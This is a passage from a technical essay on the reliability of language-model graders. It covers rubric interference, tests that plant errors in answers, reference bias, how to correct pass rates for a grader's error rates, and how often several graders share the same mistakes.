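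The 36% is about what we should expect. Most answers had close to ten criteria, and if each verdict has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so about 30% of the time. The changes are still worrying because they are systematic. When the models repeated the same evaluation, at least 98% of the verdicts stayed the same.

In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an uncited answer about business ethics. When it judged only factual support, it gave 3 out of 5 because the idea was accurate but unsupported. When it also judged understanding and readability in the same request, it gave 2 for factual support, with the explanation that the answer offered no evidence at all. The order of the criteria also matters. When the researchers shuffled them, the model's verdicts stayed completely unchanged for only 26% of answers to scientific questions.

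The study has no human labels to establish which verdict was right when a verdict changed. On HealthBench, joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's more often than separate verdicts did for two of the four models.

The table shows results from all four studies. Lower is better for average error, and higher is better for the other measures.

| Study | Material | Grader | Measure | Criteria together | Criteria separately |
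|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues | Biology answers | GPT-4.1 | Average error | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Dev and colleagues | Biology answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Average error | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Dev and colleagues | DNA orders | GPT-4.1 | Average error | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| Pan and colleagues | Replies to complex instructions | GPT-4.1 | Balanced accuracy | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Research reports | GLM-5.1 | Balanced accuracy | 1.1 points lower (four together) | Baseline |
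| Peng and colleagues | Coding trajectories | GLM-5.1 | Balanced accuracy | 23.0 points lower (four together) | Baseline |
| *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Medical conversations | Qwen3-8B | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Medical conversations | Qwen3-32B | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 83.0% |

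In RAND's separate-request method, a model makes a yes-or-no judgment on each item, and the results are added up. On the biology answers, this helped the two mini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with many criteria at once, which seems plausible.

Pan and colleagues' 12-point gap probably overstates the advantage of separate requests. They selected criteria on which joint verdicts disagreed, and they took the labels for the easy set from verdicts on individual criteria. Both choices favour separate requests. Separate requests may well have some real advantage, but the design can't show how large it is.

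Peng and colleagues' labels don't have this problem. When models graded four criteria in one request, their results on research reports hardly changed, ranging from 1.9 points worse to 0.8 points better across six models. On coding trajectories, every model did worse with four or five criteria in one request, often by more than 10 points. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the test used only a fifth of the cases. If that fifth had the same mix as the full set, it contained about 29 unmet criteria for trajectories, which determine half of the balanced accuracy score.

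The DNA orders don't fit this pattern. They are also long records of agents at work, yet GPT-4.1's error more than doubled when it judged the items separately. This may be because the 0-to-6 scale describes how far the agent got with a task, and a grader that judges each step separately may credit a late step without noticing that an earlier failure made it worthless. Dev and colleagues didn't test this explanation. GEAR's prerequisites are meant to prevent the same kind of false credit.

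For an overall score from a capable model, one request with the whole rubric is a reasonable default. When a single verdict decides the outcome, as with a gate, the evidence favours giving that criterion its own request, especially if the material is long. A tester can do both by grading the full rubric once, then rechecking each decisive criterion in its own request. None of the four studies tested this combination, but it would cost much less than a separate request for every criterion.

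The grader should explain its verdict before giving it, whichever method a tester chooses. In Pan and colleagues' test, explaining first raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 82.2% with separate requests and from 63.4% to 70.4% with joint requests.

### Clearer wording can make graders agree on the wrong thing

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested an automatic way to rewrite a criterion more clearly when several model graders disagree about it. The study used three datasets that people had already rated: news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench, and replies in a chat about a given topic. The paper does not mention giving the graders reference answers.

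Five models, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google, first graded a small part of the data. Han and Kim then found the clauses in each rubric that the models disagreed on most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. They gave Claude the disputed cases and the graders' reasons, but no human ratings. Where possible, each new clause came with examples that all five graders had passed or all five had failed.

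Almost any edit that adds detail might increase agreement, so as a control, Han and Kim had Claude follow the same instructions to edit the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those it hadn't rewritten. They also settled on their hypotheses and tests before the main evaluation.

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the graders, as intended, by 0.069 over the original rubric and 0.074 over the control. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected score for any number of graders, where 1 is perfect. But the graders came no closer to the experts, as the rank correlation between their ratings changed by −0.007, which could easily be due to chance.

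Agreement among the graders didn't clearly increase on the other two datasets. It rose by 0.027 on the chat replies, less than the 0.05 minimum Han and Kim had set, and fell by 0.012 on the medical conversations. Agreement with people didn't change reliably on either dataset.

Graders agreed with people slightly more under the control than under the targeted edits on all three datasets. The differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think disputed clauses are the right ones to rewrite. Some clauses may be disputed because they call for judgment. A precise rule would then make the graders consistent by replacing the judgment that the experts used.

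Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same replies. When the models judged all criteria together without giving reasons, the replies' scores ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the grader. When the models judged the criteria in separate requests and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. This helps testers who want results that depend less on the choice of grader, but closer agreement doesn't show that the scores are more accurate.

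The interference study has a similar problem. It trained models to give the same verdicts when judging criteria together as when judging them separately, which made the verdicts much more consistent. But for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. With this training, a grader that misses a decisive error when judging a criterion separately can learn to miss it when judging criteria together too.

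It is therefore safer to have someone who knows the subject decide what a decisive criterion should mean and then reword it. Disagreement among models can show that person which criteria to check. Han and Kim also cite earlier work in which representative examples, added context and separate requests tended to make model graders agree more with people, while more complex rubrics had the opposite effect.

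### Yes-or-no questions in an engineering course

Graders in a real course have to deal with methods that the rubric's author didn't expect. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, Chen, Chow and colleagues (2026) worked with an electrical engineering course at the University of Melbourne. Two of the researchers had marked its exercises before, using model solutions. They said the marking schemes sometimes followed one solution, so they had to trust their instincts when a student used another valid method.

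Chen and colleagues replaced the model solutions for 15 exercises with 71 yes-or-no questions, and each question was worth a fixed number of marks. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade 50 student submissions. They gave it the exercise, the student's work and the questions, but no model solution, and required it to justify each verdict. Its accuracy was 92.5%, which they describe as comparable to that of the two researchers who had graded the same work.

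This is a good result for an old model, but it doesn't measure the effect of the rubric, because Chen and colleagues compared Claude with human markers rather than with Claude grading without the questions. The human markers had also helped design the method.

The researchers concluded that the tool wasn't yet reliable enough to work alone, especially on unconventional solutions. In one exercise, for example, students had to decide whether a system is linear and justify their answer. The rubric has separate criteria for proving additivity (the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses) and homogeneity (scaling the input scales the response equally). A student can prove both properties with one combined equation, but a grader looking for two separate proofs might withhold marks, even though the criteria don't require them.

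Turning the original rubric into questions also reduced the penalty for a decisive error. In the original, a student who failed to identify the system as linear fell in the lowest level and could get at most 2 marks out of 5. In the new version, the identification is worth 1 mark, so a student who reaches the wrong conclusion loses only that mark unless the proofs fail as well.

### Average error and decisive errors

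None of these studies measures how often graders miss decisive errors separately from how often they make other mistakes. RAND's average error is the same for ten small deviations as for one large one of equal total size. Balanced accuracy separates met criteria from unmet ones but gives a missing study title the same weight as a false medical claim. Peng and colleagues note that even a few wrong verdicts can matter if they concentrate on important criteria, but they don't report whether this happened.

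A low average error can hide serious failures. GPT-4.1's average error of 0.038 on the DNA orders is about 0.23 points on the 0-to-6 scale. A grader could reach that average by being about a quarter of a point off on every answer, which would rarely matter. It could also grade about 95 in 100 answers correctly and give the other five nearly 5 points too many. If those five were the answers with decisive errors, the grader would have missed all of them.

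Balanced accuracy can hide the same problem. A grader that scores 85% might accept 95% of met criteria but reject only 75% of unmet ones. If used to filter answers, it would accept a quarter of those it should reject. Another grader with the same score might have these rates reversed and reject a quarter of the good answers.

The ProofGrader and RubricCraft results are more relevant, since better criteria helped graders withhold credit from bad proofs and reject wrong spreadsheets. But both results combine all kinds of errors, so they are only indirect evidence that a good rubric helps graders catch decisive ones.

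## Testing a grader for missed decisive errors

Suppose experts have marked 1,000 answers and found 800 right, 160 plainly wrong, and 40 that stay close to the reference but contain a decisive error. A model grader then marks the same answers. The results below are invented.

| Kind of answer | Number | Graded correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Plainly wrong | 160 | 155 | 96.9% |
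| Close to the reference but decisively wrong | 40 | 10 | 25.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The grader agrees with the experts on 96.5% of the answers, but it passes 30 of the 40 that contain a decisive error. Cohen's kappa and balanced accuracy are more careful measures, but at 0.88 and 91% they barely reveal the problem. The grader's agreement would still be 95.5% if it had missed all 40 decisive errors, and it would be 99.5% if it had caught them all.

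Reporting the 40 answers separately would show the grader's misses but not their cause. The grader may have passed those answers because they resemble the reference, or because it can't detect these errors however they are worded.

### Four sets of answers

To find out which, a tester can vary correctness and resemblance independently. This takes four sets of answers, shown here for the disease question.

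| | Worded like the reference | Worded unlike the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Right | By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease after a positive test is 0.0099 / 0.0594, about 17%. | Of 10,000 people, 99 are true positives and 495 are false positives, so about 1 in 6. |
| Wrong | By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease given a positive result is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05), about 95%. | Of 100 ill people, 99 test positive, and of 100 healthy people, 5 do, so about 19 in 20. |

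Both wrong answers leave out the prevalence. The reference is correct throughout, unlike in the swapped-reference experiment with Shere Khan and Bing Russell.

The tester starts with questions whose reference answers an expert has checked, and collects two correct answers to each question, one close to the reference and one that uses different wording or a different method. An editor then puts the same error into a copy of each. Each wrong answer has almost the same style and length as the correct answer it was made from, so style and length cannot explain a difference between the grader's verdicts on the two.

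A planted error should be consistent with the rest of the answer. If an answer gives 17% in one line and 95% in another, a grader can spot the contradiction without understanding the problem. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in copies of 720 maths solutions. To avoid such contradictions, it replaced every occurrence of the correct final value in some copies with the same wrong number. In other copies, it changed one number in the reasoning and left the final answer correct. It placed that change between 40% and 70% of the way through, so a grader couldn't find it by checking only the first or last step.

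Someone also has to confirm that the planted error is real and that the answer has no others. The process in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, is a good example. Two models must agree that a type of error can apply to an answer, since a wrong dose, for example, is possible only if the answer discusses medication. A model then inserts the error and leaves the rest alone. Automatic checks send failed attempts back, and clinicians review a subset. The correct answers need the same scrutiny, especially the unusual ones. It also helps to have the same editor lightly reword them, because otherwise only the wrong answers will have traces of editing.

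### What reference bias looks like

The next table gives invented pass rates for four kinds of grader.

| Kind of grader | Right, like the reference | Right, unlike it | Wrong, like the reference | Wrong, unlike it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97% | 96% | 4% | 5% |
| Misses the errors in any wording | 98% | 97% | 45% | 44% |
| Too strict in general | 75% | 74% | 3% | 3% |
| Biased toward the reference | 98% | 78% | 45% | 15% |

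Reference bias can raise the pass rate of answers worded like the reference among right answers, wrong answers, or both. If only wrong answers are affected, the grader is missing errors because of the similar wording, whereas an effect only among right answers means the grader is using the reference as a template and failing more of the correct answers that are worded differently.

A gap may also arise because unusual answers are harder to follow. To check this, the tester should also grade every answer without the reference. If the gap is just as large, the reference isn't causing it. A better check is to grade the answers against a second correct reference in the other style (for the disease question, one that counts people). A biased grader should then favour the answers it marked down before.

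The number of answers depends on how small a gap the tester wants to find. A pass rate *p* measured on *n* answers has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). The 25% catch rate in the opening example comes from only 40 answers, so its margin is about 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each set needs about this many answers:

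*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

That gives about 80 answers per set for pass rates of 40% and 20%, 290 for 30% and 20%, and 1,090 for 25% and 20%. Pairing the answers usually reduces the number. If the grader's two verdicts differ on 20% of the pairs, about 155 pairs are enough to detect a 10-point gap.

A hundred questions, each with all four answers, are a sensible start and will usually reveal a gap of 20 points. Ten versions of one question don't count as ten questions, because the grader's mistakes on them will be related. If a grader makes no mistakes on *n* answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so a grader that catches all of 100 planted errors could still have a miss rate of 3%.

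### Studies with planted errors

Researchers have planted errors in medical answers and data-science projects. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) does the same with competition proofs. None of the studies described here has all four sets of answers, but some have two.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a large early test of grader models in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then altered its answers, and students checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 had a fault that should cost marks, such as a wrong name, a miscalculation or a spelling mistake. The other 516 had only harmless changes, many of them paraphrases.

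In one condition, the graders had the original answer as a reference, so most of the faulty answers were close copies of the reference. GPT-4 Turbo still gave full marks to 4% of answers with faulty reasoning, 11% with factual errors, 26% with faults in long-form writing and 49% that broke the prompt's instructions. But it gave full marks to only 63% of answers with harmless changes.

Llama-3 70B did far better on the faulty answers, giving full marks to no more than 5% in any group, and a test with only planted errors would have ranked it first. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes, so it was marking nearly everything down.

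Prometheus 2 gave full marks to 62% of the answers with factual errors but only 38% of those with harmless changes. A grader that rewards closeness to the reference would produce this pattern, because changing one fact alters fewer words than paraphrasing does. But the comparison is loose, because the harmless changes came from all kinds of task and some may also have stayed close to the original wording.

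Doddapaneni and colleagues also found cases in which a grader described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, so planted-error tests should record separately whether the grader noticed the error and how much it lowered the score. The graders they tested are old now, and recent models would probably do better on most of these errors.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a small but worrying test of recent models. Researchers made seven copies of one project and put a different error in each. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, graded every copy three times. The unchanged project got 95% on average, and only one of the seven errors lowered the mark substantially. In that copy, a script generated random numbers and presented them as data from the US Geological Survey.

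The errors that hardly changed the mark included a headline with the wrong main finding and a causal claim where the analysis had estimated only an association. Many readers would call both decisive. Another was a broken cross-reference to a table, which deserves only a small deduction. A test on a single project can't establish how often graders miss decisive errors.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a related design to test the effect of other surface features. One example pairs a plain, correct statement that nothing in particular happens if a phone charges past 100% with a wrong one that cites a 2021 paper for the claim that the phone dies. If a grader prefers the wrong answer, the cause may be the citation or a gap in the grader's knowledge of phones. Testing a second pair, in which the correct answer has a citation and the wrong one does not, would help distinguish these causes.

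The best evidence on how graders treat right answers comes from unaltered answers. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected riddles from native speakers in 62 communities and had people and two model graders mark AI models' answers. One riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the reference answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. Each model grader rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had labelled as valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5% of those labelled simply as correct.

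That gap of at least 20 points among right answers is consistent with reference bias. But the two groups contain answers to different riddles, and recognising an unlisted answer may take local knowledge that the graders lack. The annotators also didn't always agree on when an answer needed the "different" label.

### Planting the error before anyone writes the answer

An edited answer may not resemble the mistakes a system makes on its own. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided this by planting errors in the source material. They took questions that came with relevant passages and had a model change one key claim in every passage that stated it. In one case, the model changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Other models then answered from the altered passages, and graders checked their answers against the originals.

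Each alteration had to be of a plausible type, change the answer to the question, appear consistently in all the passages, leave no trace of the original value and contradict the original text. Of 300 alterations, 275 passed all five checks. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions and graded all three models' answers.

The graders caught 84.6% of the errors in answers that simply repeated the false claim, but only 66.7% in answers that contained both the false claim and the true one. This fits the idea that a grader can find the right fact and overlook the wrong one beside it, although only 45 answers contained both claims. The graders compared answers with source passages and had no reference answer, so the study is not direct evidence about reference bias.

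Because all three models graded the same answers, Selvam and Ghosh could also test whether graders are more lenient with their own answers. They compared each model's verdict on its own answer with the other two models' verdicts on that same answer. Comparing a model's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on others' would be misleading, since some models write answers that are harder to grade. Models caught planted errors in their own answers 0.5 points less often than the other models did, a difference that could easily be chance. A similar design could test for reference bias by having one grader judge the same answer against two different references.

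The graders also flagged answers that had avoided the planted claim, and the automatic scoring counted 209 of these verdicts as false alarms. A person reviewed 25 of them and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained a different, real error, in two the labels were wrong, and one case was unclear. One answer, for example, avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with a lease-accounting rule that another body had issued.

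With only 25 reviewed cases and one reviewer, genuine false alarms could make up as much as 12% of the apparent ones. But a tester who trusted the automatic count would have penalized the graders for reporting real errors. It is therefore important to ask graders to name the error they found, and to have a person read the apparent false alarms before counting them. Some apparent misses need review too, since only six of the nine the reviewer checked were genuine.

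### Correcting an observed pass rate

Near-copies are far more common in the four-set test than among ordinary answers, so the test's error rates can't be used to correct a system's score. To correct the score, people need to mark a random sample of the system's own answers, which gives two rates. The true-accept rate *a* is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the false-accept rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that it passes.

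If *T* is the true share of right answers, the observed pass rate *O* is made up of right answers that the grader passed and wrong ones that it passed:

*O* = *aT* + *f*(1 − *T*)

The right-hand side equals *f* + *T*(*a* − *f*). Subtracting *f* and dividing by (*a* − *f*) gives the correction:

*T* = (*O* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

The true rate is the observed rate minus the false-accept rate, divided by the difference between the true-accept and false-accept rates. In the opening example, the grader passed 83.5% of the answers, with a true-accept rate *a* of 100% and a false-accept rate *f* of 35/200 = 17.5%. The correction gives 0.66 / 0.825 = 80%, which is the true rate.

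Correcting pass rates for each grader's error rates can also make very different graders agree. In Feng and colleagues' pilot study, strict string matching passed 47.5% of 141 answers, and a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference passed 69.5%. The looser rule rejected 19 of the 115 right answers and accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. After correction, both pass rates become 81.6%, the true share of right answers. They match exactly because the error rates come from the same answers, and they would match less closely on new ones.

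Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *a* and *f*. Because the formula divides by (*a* − *f*), it magnifies errors when *a* and *f* are close. If a grader passes 90% of right answers (*a*) and 80% of wrong ones (*f*), an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes 10 points in the corrected figure.

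In one example, Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 human-marked answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide for the true pass rate. The grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. But the observed pass rate is also 30%, so the true rate is close to zero and the interval can extend only upward. If the pass rate were 50%, their formula would require nearly 900 marked answers, half of them right and half wrong. They suggest marking a small pilot sample first, then devoting the rest of the marking to whichever kind of answer contributes more to the uncertainty.

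No formula can recover errors that a grader never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If such a grader reports no errors, the true error rate could be almost anything, and only human marking can narrow it down. If it reports a rate of 3%, catches a fifth of all errors and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 15%.

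### How a ranking reverses

The correction also assumes that the grader's measured error rates hold for the system being graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of reviewers' comments and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were constant. If the rates differ between two systems, a tester who makes this assumption can rank the worse system first.

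Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers from both systems but passes more wrong answers from one of them.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 60% | 68% |
| False-accept rate | 40% | 10% |
| Right answers passed, as a share of all answers | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| Wrong answers passed, as a share of all answers | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Observed pass rate | 73.0% | 67.8% |

The worse system leads by 5.2 points. Correcting each score with that system's own rates restores the true scores of 60% and 68%. But if the tester pools the two systems and uses a false-accept rate of 25% for both, the corrected scores are 68.6% and 61.1%, and the worse system's lead grows to about 7.4 points. If the grader beats guessing, shared rates can never correct the order, because the correction only divides the observed gap by a positive number.

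A single grader can easily have such unequal rates. The grader in the opening example passed 3% of plainly wrong answers and 75% of wrong answers that were close to the reference. Its false-accept rate would be about 40% if half of a system's wrong answers were close to the reference, and about 10% if a tenth were. A system could raise its score by learning to write like the references without being right more often.

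Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that two model graders ranked a less accurate model above a more accurate one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. The graders read the models' reasoning without the final answer or a reference and judged whether it led to the correct option. Both graders put Qwen ahead, one by 12.7 points and the other by 11.5.

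The main cause was that right answers from different models were accepted at different rates. Mistral Large, one of the graders, passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its false-accept rates were similar, at about 60% for Qwen and 65% for Gemma, so a tester who checked only for false accepts would have missed the problem.

Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points under Mistral Large. Using separate rates for each model removed the lead, but the interval for the difference ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from people's marks on a sample of each model's answers and uses the grader only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of the true 4.8.

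Before comparing systems, a tester should measure how often the grader passes wrong answers and fails right ones for each system. If these rates clearly differ between systems, it isn't safe to apply the same correction to all of them. If the grader passes wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, it's better to rely on the human marks and make a weaker claim.

### Why more graders may not help

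Adding a second grader helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each grader passes 20% of decisive errors, and the tester rejects an answer if either grader rejects it. If their misses are independent, 4% of the errors get past both, but if they share two thirds of their misses, about 13% do. False rejects also add up, as they do with several gates.

The two graders in *CulturalRiddles*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, shared about two thirds of their errors. Both were also more lenient toward the strongest models. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. Strong models may make mistakes that look more like right answers, which would inflate their scores, as in the invented ranking. Each grader still agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with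 a kappa of roughly 0.8.

Graders that work quite differently can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary model graders with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict but no explanation. They took each decision model's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets of human ratings and checked the verdicts three ordinary graders had given on the same cases.

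| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graders' verdicts that repeated the mistake | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if mistakes were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are already high because graders often share a general tendency, such as rating lower than people do. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated these figures from how often each grader gave the same wrong rating in comparable cases. Combining the graders' verdicts never clearly beat the best single grader. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to an ordinary grader often cut costs by more than half, but it raised accuracy over the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with a cut-off chosen in hindsight.

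Some of these shared mistakes may not be real mistakes, because most of Jev's confident errors in the sets with several human raters were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The ratings also measured qualities such as grammar and helpfulness, so they don't show how often graders share a missed decisive error.

How much two graders' misses overlap depends on the material, and the overlap was much smaller among the three leading models in Peng and colleagues' test of single criteria. A tester can measure the overlap by giving both graders the planted errors and counting how many both miss. If the second grader also misses most of the errors that the first one misses, adding it isn't worth the cost.

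### When to send answers to experts

Disagreement between model graders is a good reason to ask a person. In *CulturalRiddles*, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where the model graders disagreed, 8.4 times the rate in the cases where the graders agreed. Since people also find these answers hard to judge, two experts should mark them independently, without seeing the graders' verdicts.

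But if experts see only disputed answers, they won't catch the errors that both graders missed, because the graders agree on those answers. Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the answers that both graders passed. In the opening example, 35 of the 835 passed answers were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about four wrong answers. Even if a sample of 100 contained none, up to 3% of the passed answers could still be wrong, or about 25 of the 835.

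The tester can add a second sample of passed answers that are especially close to the reference, since the grader is most likely to have missed an error in those because of the resemblance. The tester should keep this sample separate from the random one when calculating error rates, because including it would make false accepts look more common than they are. When one wrong answer could cause serious harm, as with a medical dose, an expert should check the decisive point in every answer that passes.
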